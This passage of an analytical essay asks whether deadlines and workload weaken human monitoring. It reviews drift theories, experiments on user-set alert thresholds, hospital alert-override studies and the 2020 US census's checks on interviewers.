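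This theory explains why thresholds could keep loosening even if no single decision aimed at that. Rasmussen regards a safety campaign as a push against this trend that works only while it continues. He puts more hope in making the boundary visible. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that wears away under pressure.

Vaughan's theory of the normalization of deviance describes how a group changes what it regards as safe. The group sees a sign of danger, examines it, and officially reinterprets it as acceptable. The signs at NASA were hard to read at the time. Flights with seal damage alternated with flights without any. The worst damage up to then came in January 1985 after three unusually cold nights, but engineers had no proof that cold was to blame and did not expect such weather again. By the middle of that year the seals were eroding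 on every flight, and the engineers took this as confirmation that they understood the joint. People can likewise come to find an alert reassuring when it appears every day.

Vaughan gives pressure a less direct role than one might expect. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she chose the case because it looked like typical misconduct, with production pressure and broken rules. She ended up attributing the disaster to people who conformed to the rules and culture of their workplace. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, lists two causes besides the schedule: knowledge was scattered among groups that didn't share it, and there was a culture of playing down or dismissing unwelcome test results.

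The schedule still mattered a great deal, because NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, and continued funding depended on frequent launches. After officials declared the shuttle "operational", engineers could not interrupt flights to find out why the seals behaved as they did, as long as their existing data made flying look acceptable. Pressure did damage partly by preventing tests that might have shown where the danger began. An organisation whose reviewers are too busy to test cases below the threshold similarly lacks the evidence it would need to recognise erosion.

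The burden of proof made this worse. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a minimum temperature of 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers demanded the same quantitative proof for stopping a launch as for approving one, and the engineers' charts included data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30°F. The managers also knew that a 53°F limit would apply to every later flight, which would seriously complicate a tight schedule. Vaughan argues that, in hindsight, the engineers' concern should have been enough to stop the launch.

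In *The ETTO Principle* (efficiency-thoroughness trade-off), Hollnagel starts from the way people adjust their work to circumstances. Hollnagel explains that people and organisations have to divide their time and effort between preparing an activity and carrying it out. They lean towards thoroughness when safety and quality come first, and towards efficiency when output does. They cannot maximise both, but they need at least a little of each. Hounsgaard (2018) lists some rules of thumb people use to save time, such as "It looks fine" and "It is not really important". Hollnagel (2010) warns that when efficiency dominates, people can miss preconditions and look for the results they expect.

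Hollnagel's principle does not require any drift, because the same adjustments that occasionally end in failure also get the work done on ordinary days. *failures and etto* (Vinson, 2006) quotes a passage in which Hollnagel treats the flexibility of human work as the reason for both its efficiency and its failures. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on an alert that needs ten minutes is using the same skill that lets her clear 50 trivial ones before lunch.

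The theories suggest different outcomes once a deadline has passed. If reviewers were only trading thoroughness for speed, as Hollnagel describes, they should become more careful again when they have time. In Vaughan's account, the looser standard should persist because reviewers have come to believe it is safe. Rasmussen's theory suggests an outcome somewhere between these, because staff still want to save effort after the deadline but managers push less hard. An organisation's threshold in the quiet months after a rush is therefore better evidence about the mechanism than the loosening itself.

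### Explanations fitted after accidents

The weakness of drift theories is that they are based largely on past accidents. Rasmussen cites court reports on disasters such as the chemical release at Bhopal, the ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, and finds in them a systematic migration towards accident under pressure to cut costs. Vaughan writes that each decision at NASA seemed routine at the time, and that the people involved saw the overall direction only in hindsight. If they could not see the drift, it is unclear how an outsider could have predicted where it would lead.

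Accident reports also give no basis for comparison. If nine in ten firms in an industry are under pressure to cut costs, about nine in ten accidents will happen at firms under that pressure, even if it plays no part in causing them. To learn whether pressure matters, researchers would also have to study firms that loosened their safeguards without an accident and firms that kept them intact under the same pressure. NASA sometimes kept its safeguards intact. Its managers and engineers had cancelled launches many times before Challenger despite the schedule, and the theory does not predict why they would give way on one occasion and not on the others.

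Some of the claims are also hard to refute. Rasmussen says that if an extra safety measure had prevented the immediate cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. That may be true, but an organisation that goes years without an accident does not count against it. And if thresholds that return to normal after a deadline support Hollnagel and thresholds that stay high support Vaughan, neither result refutes the general idea that pressure erodes safety.

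Some of Rasmussen's evidence comes from traffic research rather than disasters. This research found that drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes, and road users to separate bicycle paths, in ways that offset the intended gain in safety. These findings show that people adjust to a safeguard, but not that deadlines or staff shortages make organisations weaken one. Vaughan's study deserves more weight than a typical account written after the event, because she started with a simpler theory about pressure and gave it up when the archives contradicted it.

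A fair test would record thresholds and overrides before anybody knew the outcome, and compare busy periods with quiet ones or the weeks before and after a new deadline. Studies of overrides in hospitals come closer to this than any accident report can. Researchers can use the theories to decide what to measure in such tests, but the theories cannot replace the results.

### Experiments on people who set their own thresholds

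Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers can calculate the best threshold in advance and see how far people depart from it. If people naturally prefer fewer alerts, their settings should be too high more often than too low.

Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen published a pioneering study of this kind in 1998. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues reported that people who adjusted a warning system's threshold themselves performed nearly as well as people whose system automatically used the best one. Yet about 30% of the adjustments people made went the wrong way. We cannot tell from this figure whether they leaned towards fewer alerts.

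Botzer and colleagues ran two experiments with 129 engineering students in all. Each student played a quality inspector whose only information about a product was a light, red for faulty or green for intact. The students set the threshold at which the light turned red and could change it after every ten products. They knew how common faults were and how many points they would lose for each kind of error. In the first experiment, for instance, students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the other way round. One group was told nothing more. A second group could also see what share of faulty and of intact products the light would classify correctly at each setting. A third group saw how likely a red or green light was to be right.

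Students generally moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When the first experiment swapped the penalties for the two errors, so that false alarms carried the larger penalty, students should have required evidence nearly six times as strong to turn the light red. On average they required evidence only about 1.6 times as strong. Students who saw each light's reliability lost the fewest points, 8.7 per product compared with 11.8 for those who received no extra information.

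The average settings of the two groups with extra information show how the errors were distributed:

| Share of products that were faulty | More costly error | Students who saw how reliable each light was | Students who saw the share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | Too few alerts | Too many |
| 15% | False alarm | Too many | Too many |
| 85% | Miss | Too few | Too few |
| 85% | False alarm | Too many | Too few |
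| 30% | False alarm | Too many | Too many |
| 30% | Miss | Too few | Too few |
| 85% (second experiment) | False alarm | Too many | Too few |

Seven of the 14 average thresholds were too high, which means too few alerts, and seven were too low. Across all three groups in the first experiment, thresholds were slightly too high on average, but this error was much smaller than the differences between individual students. So there is no clear sign of a general preference for fewer alerts.

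When misses were the worse error, the students gave too few alerts in five of the six averages, because they did not adjust enough for how much worse a miss was. This pattern matters for safety monitors, most of which exist because misses are serious. But real monitors usually look for rare events, which raises the best threshold, and people who adjust too little for rarity would set theirs too low. The experiments cannot show which error would be larger when events are rare, since even the lowest fault rate was 15%.

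Many students in Botzer and colleagues' experiments said they had looked for a setting that made one kind of result about 95% certain and another about 85%. The researchers predict that if people insist that at least 80% of alerts be justified when fewer than 1 case in 1,000 is faulty, they will set extremely high thresholds and detect very few faults. In the worked example, 80% precision would allow one false alarm for every four true alerts, but even the higher threshold produces about 100 false alarms for 6 true ones. Nobody in the experiments faced such a choice, so the prediction remains untested. But it suggests that a manager who wants a respectable level of precision could badly weaken a monitor without being under any pressure.

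*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) identifies two reasons why people find it so hard to adjust alert thresholds. The correct threshold is difficult to work out, especially because users react strongly to false alarms, and the information needed to calculate it is difficult to collect. A strong reaction to false alarms would push thresholds up. Missing information could push them either way, though if it is mostly about misses, it too should favour fewer alerts. The paper analyses what users would need to know but does not measure what they choose.

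*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) provides the clearest evidence of a preference for fewer alerts. In a simulated computer security task, participants who could choose their own threshold preferred high ones, and those with a greater appetite for financial risk chose higher ones still. Participants who could choose also did better than those with a fixed low threshold, trusted the system more, reported a lower workload and acted on its alarms more often. A preference for fewer alerts is therefore not always a mistake, and here it may have corrected a threshold that was too low.

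Fewer alerts do not always help, either. In cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, a warning system with four false alarms for every miss improved pilots' accuracy and their performance on a second task. People also may not recognise which kind of system suits them. Gadala and colleagues found that users of their simulated spell checker were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold at which they made fewer errors.

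All these experiments leave out much of what the argument depends on. Botzer and colleagues' students could take as long as they liked to choose a threshold, and after each product the screen showed whether they had been right and how many points they had lost. Misses were as easy to see as false alarms, and the student who had set the threshold lost points for them. Under those conditions, one would expect roughly balanced errors. A direct test could use the same task but limit students' time, have each alert use up some of it, and hide most of their misses until the end. If their thresholds then rose further than the lost time justified, that would be evidence of erosion.

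## Whether busy people override more alerts

Most doctors cannot change the threshold at which hospital software raises an alert, but many can override the alert with a click. If operational pressure weakens monitoring through overrides, the same doctor should override more justified alerts on a busy day than on a quiet one. Hospital software records each alert and the doctor's response, so researchers can study millions of overrides.

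People could respond less to alerts because of overload, meaning they have too much to do at the moment to give an alert proper attention. They could also become desensitized, having seen so many alerts that they barely notice a new one even when they have time. Overload should ease when the rush ends, but desensitization should not. Operational pressure causes overload directly but causes desensitization only indirectly, for instance when a staff cut leaves each remaining person with more alerts.

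### Workload and repetition in New York clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both mechanisms using the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

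For the reminders, the researchers compared clinicians with one another and adjusted for other differences between them:

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | 1% higher (not significant) |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| One more type of illness per patient, on average | 51% lower (just short of significance) |
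| One more drug warning per visit | 91% higher |

The result for visits is null and quite precise, with plausible values ranging from no change to a 2% rise. But the number of visits a year is a poor measure of pressure. The middle half of the clinicians had between 630 and 2,287 visits a year, a range that probably reflects how many hours they worked at the clinics, and a part-time doctor can be rushed in every appointment. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their result is evidence against the idea that a heavy year makes people careless, but it provides little evidence about whether clinicians override more alerts when they are rushed.

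Ancker and colleagues interpret the effects of extra and repeated reminders as overload, because clinicians have to pick out the useful ones from a larger number. But ignoring reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more of them, since an ignored reminder may come back at the patient's next visit. Overload does not explain why clinicians with more drug warnings accepted nearly twice as many reminders. The researchers suspect some unmeasured difference between patients, but such a difference could also explain the results that fit their theory.

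Their test of desensitization was much smaller, because only six reminders were new enough and common enough to follow over time. If clinicians became desensitized, acceptance of each reminder should have started high and then fallen. This happened for one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But the network had used the same records system since 2003, and a typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year, so some may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

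### Changes over months and over a shift

Researchers can separate the mechanisms better by following the same people over time. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital that had introduced a new records system. The system showed drug alerts as text below the prescription, without interrupting the doctor. Over 18 months, doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, leaving the order unchanged. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

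The one-year delay does not fit simple desensitization, which should reduce attention from the start. Overload could explain it, since the number of alerts also rose after the first year and override rates climbed most among doctors who received the most alerts. A fall in the quality of the alerts could also explain it. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were right, and they had no measure of how busy the doctors were.

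Studies of bedside alarms cover hours instead of months. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, describes a study that filmed nurses for 210 hours and analysed 4,962 alarms. Nurses responded more slowly when a patient had set off many false alarms in the previous two hours. On general wards, 99% of the alarms were false. This looks like rapid desensitization, but the earlier alarms also added to the nurses' work, which may have slowed their responses.

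Workload and alarms are hard to separate because they tend to rise together, so comparing busy shifts with quiet ones partly means comparing shifts with different numbers of alarms. In *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments*, staff ratings of the two workloads had a correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, a survey of intensive care nurses, found no significant correlation between alarm fatigue and mental workload.

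A larger video study followed 38 nurses and 100 children at a Philadelphia hospital. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. These results are consistent with overload, although a nurse with a single patient is probably also closer to the bed.

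However, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in that study required action, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses reached those patients in under a minute on average. The busier nurses may have mainly postponed alarms that did not require action. With only 50 that did, it would be hard to tell whether workload delayed the response to those too.

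### Ward rounds in London

Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, compared the same wards at hurried and less hurried times. Observers watched 18 staff on three heart wards of a London hospital as they dealt with 119 alerts. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds, when a team moves from bed to bed, and 51% at other times. Nearly all of the clear evidence for a difference came from one type of alert:

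| Alert | Overridden during ward rounds | Overridden at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the patient's risk of blood clots | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Review an antibiotic | 31 of 41 (76%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |

The difference for antibiotic alerts was small enough to be due to chance. The blood clot alert blocked all prescribing until the doctor filled in a risk assessment or gave a reason for overriding. Junior doctors told the researchers that they did not have time for the assessment before the round moved on and normally did it in the afternoon. If so, patients were assessed a few hours late, which is much less serious than not being assessed at all. The study is good evidence that people override an alert when they have no time to comply, but it does not show that patients lost much protection.

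Bell and colleagues also found that pressure on some staff may create false alarms for others. Some prescribers entered the day of the prescription as the date for reviewing an antibiotic, so the review alert appeared too early and their colleagues overrode it. The researchers suggest that junior staff entered this date because they were short of time. A hospital that looked only at the overrides would blame the software.

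### Right and wrong overrides

An override rate includes both correct and mistaken overrides. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, of which 10 are justified. On a quiet day, the doctor accepts those 10 and overrides the rest. On a busy day, the doctor also overrides 5 of the justified ones. The override rate rises only from 90% to 95%, but half of the protection is lost. If the busy doctor also accepted 5 false alarms by mistake, the rate would stay at 90%. The rate can also rise harmlessly if the software starts to produce more false alarms.

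To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read patients' records and judge each override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share depended heavily on the type of alert. It ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, but went as low as 44% for dose alerts and 14% for alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

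Even clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 32% put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found only 7.3% of 382 alert cases clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen alert types that doctors often overrode.

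Poly and colleagues report that "will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert. That reason is valid only if somebody does monitor the patient, and an understaffed ward may have nobody free to do it. Pressure could therefore make an otherwise sound override dangerous without changing the override rate.

Poly and colleagues did not collect data on how busy the prescribers were, so their review cannot show whether pressure leads to worse overrides. The closest evidence is an older chart review, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which experts judged overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor they could link to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This supports the idea that overload leads to worse overrides, but the load came from the software, not from a deadline or a staff shortage.

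### Experiments that varied the alarms

Experiments can separate causes that occur together on a ward. In two experiments from 2007, one with 84 students and one with 48, participants did tracking, resource management and monitoring tasks with an alarm's help. The researchers varied the alarm threshold and the workload. Under a light workload, students reacted faster to true alarms when the threshold was high. But they performed best overall with a low threshold, because the high one missed more events. The choice of threshold mattered more under a heavy workload, so alerts may matter most when staff are busiest.

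In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) asked 30 nurses and nursing assistants to look after three mannequins in a simulated ward. Fifteen worked with a monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and the other 15 worked with settings adapted to the patient, which produced 11. The group with fewer alarms responded to 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the default group, and rated its workload lower. Across all 30 people, perceived workload and response rate had a correlation of −0.54, so people who felt busier tended to respond to a smaller share of alarms.

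This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The two groups differed so much in both workload and response that the gap between them would produce a correlation of about −0.5 even if workload made no difference within either group. The researchers never varied workload while keeping the alarms the same.

The response rates also don't show whether anyone neglected an important alarm. Both groups received the same eight alarms that needed action, and the seven that the adapted settings removed needed none. On average, the default group responded to about 12 alarms and the adapted group to between 9 and 10, so the default group could have responded to all eight important alarms and skipped only ones that needed no action.

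*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) kept the number of alarms constant. Its 51 participants, most of them recruited through university computing courses and mailing lists, acted as junior security analysts. Each examined 50 reports of suspicious logins and decided which to pass to a senior colleague. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

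The second group, which had more false alarms, took about 40% longer than the first, with a median of 18.8 minutes compared with 13.4. This suggests that bad alarms alone don't make people dismissive. One participant said they had escalated doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. The typical participant in each group caught about 85% of the true alarms. The average was lower in the group with more false alarms (69% compared with 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person in that group saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

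The precision of the analysts' decisions fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, mainly because the second group had more false alarms to misjudge. Both groups judged about three quarters of all alarms correctly, and the second group did not report a heavier workload.

These participants had no deadline and no other work, and they faced 50 alarms, not thousands. In a fixed shift, spending 40% more time on each alarm would soon create a backlog. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment on phishing emails, in which detection suffered only when 99% of alarms were false, about the same share as on the hospital wards that ECRI describes. The 50-alarm experiment shows that people can stay careful despite many false alarms when they have time, but not how long they would keep it up.

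### Experiments that varied the time

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, varied time pressure by giving 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife. Half of the bags contained one. In half of the trials, an automated aid first indicated whether it had detected a threat. For every 60 bags, the aid raised 37 alerts, of which 29 were correct, and missed one threat.

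People given ten seconds correctly judged 94.3% of the dangerous bags, compared with 83.9% for people given five seconds. Halving the time nearly tripled the misses, from about 6% to 16%, while false alarms rose by only 4 percentage points. Time pressure made people worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones and raised their threshold of evidence for calling a bag dangerous.

Part of that shift may come from the rules of the experiment. When a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded "no threat", so any unfinished search of a dangerous bag counted as a miss. Some workplaces have a similar rule, for example letting a case go ahead when its alert expires unreviewed. Others hold the case until someone decides, so the same pressure would cause delays instead of misses.

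Time pressure harmed performance about as much with the aid as without it. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that it changed how much people relied on the aid. In two similar experiments that allowed 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag, the effect of time pressure depended on when people saw the aid's advice. Time pressure harmed their performance when they saw the advice before doing their own search. When the advice came after the search, time pressure harmed only people who had no aid.

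Other experiments found that hurried people follow automated advice more, rather than overriding it. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended more on an automated aid, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable and hurt them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier work with the same pattern, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone.

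These findings are compatible with those from the London ward rounds if pressure pushes people towards the quickest response. In the laboratory, agreeing with the aid took no longer than disagreeing. On the ward round, overriding an alert took a click and a reason, while complying took a risk assessment. Approval prompts in AI coding tools are closer to the ward round, since approving is usually the fastest way to get on with the work. If so, an organisation could reduce the effect of pressure on how people respond to alerts by making the safe response quick. Bell and colleagues similarly suggest that alerts should include a link to the action they call for.

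### What researchers have not tested

Recent studies report that clinicians blame time pressure. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Busy periods such as ward rounds brought on alert fatigue even in doctors who did not normally have it, and one doctor said it came "in waves". This pattern fits overload, but the doctors also described habits that persist outside busy periods. New doctors learned from watching colleagues that dismissing alerts was normal, and doctors who became more careful after a mistake tended to become less careful again.

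Interviews can show what people notice about their own behaviour, but not how often they override a justified alert. Much of the wider literature has the same limit. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) lists time pressure and workload among 132 factors that affect whether hospital staff use such software. Of the 67 papers it covers, 52% used surveys and only 19% analysed data from the systems themselves.

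None of the studies described here randomly assigned trained staff to work with more or less time, gave them realistic alerts, and checked whether their overrides were right. Rieger and colleagues came closest, but they used novices, and half of their bags were dangerous, whereas most real monitors look for something rare. The hospital studies had trained staff and realistic alerts, but they did not control the pressure, and most did not judge whether the overrides were right. None of them followed the same people during and after a deadline or a staff shortage.

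Researchers could test whether time pressure makes people override more alerts by adapting an existing study. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2014), in *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations*, had 97 nurses judge 25 patient scenarios, with a limit of 20 seconds for 12 of them and no limit for the rest. They drew the scenarios from real patient records, so they knew the correct answers. Researchers could add automated alerts to similar scenarios, make most of the alerts false, and make overriding an alert faster than checking it. They could then lift the time limit and measure how quickly people went back to checking.

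## The 2020 United States census

The 2020 United States census is closer to a before-and-after test of deadlines than the hospital studies were, because the Census Bureau's deadline moved several times on known dates and government auditors examined what happened to its monitoring. The dates help separate the changes that followed the new deadline from earlier ones.

### How the Bureau checked its interviewers

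About two thirds of households answered the census on their own, and the Bureau sent temporary interviewers to the rest. An interviewer can save effort by inventing a household's answers. Census staff call this curbstoning, because the interviewer could do it while sitting at the curb outside the house.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from the 2020 Decennial Census* (2022) lists nine alerts that concerned the quality of interviewers' work:

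| Alert | What set it off |
|---|---|
| Short interview | A full or partial interview took less than 2 minutes |
| Long distance | The interviewer finished the work about 5,000 feet or more from the address |
| No proxy attempt | On two or more cases in a day, the interviewer ignored a prompt to ask a neighbour or other stand-in |
| Unconfirmed vacancy | The interviewer reported an empty home, and the next two attempts did not confirm it |
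| Unconfirmed deletion | The interviewer reported that an address should come off the list, and the next two attempts did not confirm it |
| Four "high rate" alerts | Compared with colleagues, the interviewer had unusually many completed cases, attempts per hour, refusals or one-person households |

The high-rate alerts could loosen under pressure without anybody changing a setting. If a deadline makes every interviewer hurry, the average speed rises, and an interviewer has to work even faster to trigger an alert.

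Each alert went to a field supervisor, who had to ask the interviewer about it and record the explanation and the action taken. If the alert stayed unresolved, a manager received a "stale" alert. Training materials described resolving alerts as a supervisor's most important duty.

The software raised about 6.5 million quality alerts, or about 22 for each of the 298,000 interviewers who completed at least one case. Few of these alerts can have involved invented data. The Bureau eventually failed 1,400 interviewers for falsifying data, deliberately breaking procedures or repeatedly performing badly. They had completed 415,000 cases, so one alert for each case would have made up only 6% of the total. The alerts also served to catch honest mistakes, so more of them may have been useful, but a supervisor looking for fraud faced a great many false alarms.

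The Bureau's other main check was the repeat interview, in which a different interviewer contacted the household again. Software compared the two sets of answers, and clerks examined those that did not match. The Bureau aimed to recheck about 5% of eligible cases. It chose some at random, so that every interviewer would have at least one case checked, and others because an interviewer's work differed statistically from that of colleagues. Staff could also add cases from any interviewer they suspected. When an interviewer failed the check, the software was supposed to block new assignments with a "stop work" flag, and other interviewers were supposed to redo all of that person's eligible cases.

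### A deadline that kept moving

Before the pandemic, the Bureau planned to send out interviewers from May 13 to July 31, 2020. It then tentatively moved the end date to October 31. Interviewing started in some areas on July 16 and covered the whole country by August 9. On August 3, the Bureau announced that it would finish by September 30, which left less than eight weeks of nationwide fieldwork instead of twelve.

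By law, the Census Bureau had until December 31 to deliver the population totals that determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), Congress did not approve the plan to continue counting through the end of October.

A district court then ordered the Bureau to continue until October 31. According to *2020 Census*, a report on the end of fieldwork, a Supreme Court ruling on October 13 allowed the Bureau to stop, and it did so two days later. The Bureau reported that it had counted 99.98% of housing units, but an invented household would also count as complete in that figure. The Bureau released the totals on April 26, 2021, nearly four months after the deadline.

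### Fewer repeat interviews

Two of the changes to monitoring were responses to the shorter schedule. The Bureau limited attempts at each repeat interview to three days instead of six, and it switched off random selection for nearly half of the roughly two-month operation. Officials told the inspector general's office that they took both steps to reduce the number of repeat interviews and meet the new deadlines.

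The sources disagree about how long the three-day limit lasted. Zabarsky dates it from August 3 to September 5, nearly five weeks. The National Academies place the change in early September and say it lasted about two weeks, until a federal judge's order reversed it. Zabarsky gives exact dates and wrote less than four months later, so the longer period is probably right. But Zabarsky describes the return to six days without mentioning the court, which could suggest that the Bureau acted voluntarily.

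By the end of fieldwork, the Bureau had not completed 355,000 of the 1.94 million repeat interviews it had selected, or 18%. Zabarsky breaks them down by how hard staff had tried:

| Days on which staff tried to reach the household | Unfinished repeat interviews |
|---|---|
| None | nearly 96,000 |
| One to three | about 182,000 |
| Four or five | about 18,000 |
| Six or more | more than 59,000 |

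The last group would have remained unfinished even under the original rules. The other 296,000 or so received less effort than the Bureau had planned, but further attempts would have reached only some of those households. Reduced effort therefore prevented at most about 15% of the Bureau's checks, and probably a good deal less. The three-day limit may not explain all of the 182,000 cases, since staff could have closed some after September 5, when time was running out. The National Academies say that most cases received six attempts, but only about one in six of the unfinished repeat interviews did.

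Switching off random selection may have done more damage. Random checks find rare offenders slowly, but they are a form of below-threshold testing because they can catch an interviewer whose work looks normal. Bureau staff said that statistical selection would make up for the loss by picking out problematic interviewers, but it could not pick out those whose work looked normal. It also worked badly for the interviewers it did pick out, because more than 170,000 of the repeat interviews it selected were left unfinished.

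As a result, nearly 103,000 interviewers, or 35%, had no completed repeat interview. If they had been checked and had failed at the same rate as the others, about 740 more interviewers would have failed. The true number is probably lower, because interviewers who completed only a few cases were less likely to have one checked.

The Bureau had also planned to continue repeat interviews for a week after ordinary fieldwork ended, but it stopped both on the same day. Clerks kept reviewing a backlog and failed about 350 interviewers after October 15, too late for anyone to redo their 111,000 eligible cases. In all, the Bureau did not finish redoing 175,000 of the 415,000 cases completed by interviewers it had failed.

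Training guides told clerks to pass inconclusive cases and move on, which affected nearly 69,000 repeat interviews, about 10% of those that clerks passed. The Bureau encouraged this practice so that cases would not sit for a long time, a concern about the backlog rather than any particular end date. Each supervisor oversaw 25 to 30 clerks, and supervisors reviewed only an estimated 20% of completed cases. The inspector general's office sampled 68 of the inconclusive cases and found that 44 lacked adequate notes.

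### Alerts marked as resolved

In February 2020, the Bureau gave supervisors a third day before escalation to ease the burden on managers. Weeks earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *2020 Census* (2020) had reported that staff left 15% of alerts unresolved in a 2018 trial. The Bureau agreed with the report's advice to monitor nationally whether staff resolved alerts on time.

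A longer limit reduces the number of stale alerts even if supervisors work no faster, because an alert resolved on the third day no longer reaches a manager. It also means that an interviewer can keep making mistakes for another day before a manager hears about it.

Zabarsky examined 3.1 million alerts of all kinds, including ones about payroll and productivity, from the first 19 days of nationwide fieldwork. After three days, supervisors had still not resolved 11.9% of them. Escalation did not help much, since 46% of the 191,089 stale alerts were still open after three more days.

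These delays did not get worse as the deadline approached. The Bureau reported that 8.8% of alerts over the whole operation were still open after three days. If both figures count the same kinds of alert, the rate outside those 19 days was about 7.5%. Supervisors may have become better at the job or started to clear alerts with less care.

The notes supervisors left suggest that many took little care. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General sampled 68 quality alerts, 65 lacked the required explanation from the interviewer or an account of the supervisor's actions. Some supervisors wrote only "resolved" or "fixed", and others used emojis. One closed a long-distance alert with "done from car". Across all 6.5 million quality alerts, 28% had a note of one to three words. But these figures cover the whole operation, so they do not show whether the notes got worse under the shorter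 schedule.

The Bureau disputed the finding, saying that supervisors had resolved the alerts, that only 0.12% remained unresolved when data collection ended, and that the auditors had relied on very small samples. The inspector general's office answered that a supervisor can mark an alert "resolved" without investigating it, so the 0.12% leaves out any alerts closed that way.

The Bureau's objection about sample size is weak here. The 68 alerts were a statistical sample, large enough to estimate with 90% confidence that between 91.4% and 99.8% of quality alerts lacked the required information. The objection is stronger against some other findings, which come from six of the Bureau's 248 local offices. The auditors chose those offices because they relied most heavily on answers from neighbours and other proxies.

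The missing notes are harder to interpret. A supervisor who typed only "fixed" broke the rule about notes but may still have phoned the interviewer and solved the problem, which mattered more. The auditors could have checked by asking a sample of interviewers whether anyone had contacted them about their alerts. Still, the inspector general's office is right that a count of closed alerts cannot show whether supervisors investigated them.

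Supervisors also had reason to distrust some alerts. In the six offices, 36% of quality alerts were about distance, although more than 93% of people there lived in densely populated areas. The Bureau said some of these alerts appeared to be errors. If so, supervisors might have cleared them quickly because they were a nuisance, even with plenty of time to review them.

Other gaps in monitoring could have arisen without a deadline. A programming error stopped the "no proxy attempt" alert from working at 57 offices. Interviewers could also switch off location tracking on their phones, as they had to in places such as military areas, and supervisors received no alert when they did. About 6 million cases had no location data. One interviewer submitted 6,700 of 6,800 cases without it before failing on September 24.

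### Failed interviewers who kept working

The stop-work flag was supposed to keep a failed interviewer from receiving new cases, but staff in local offices could override it. Of the 1,400 interviewers who failed, 240 (17%) went on working, one of them for 55 days. Bureau officials explained how staff could reactivate an interviewer but did not explain why staff had done so.

The deadline is an obvious motive, because an office that acted on the flag would lose a worker at the busiest time. The loss could be large, since interviewers who failed a check had completed about 300 cases each, roughly twice the average for all interviewers. But someone who completes more cases also has more chances to fail a check, so this difference does not show that invented interviews are faster.

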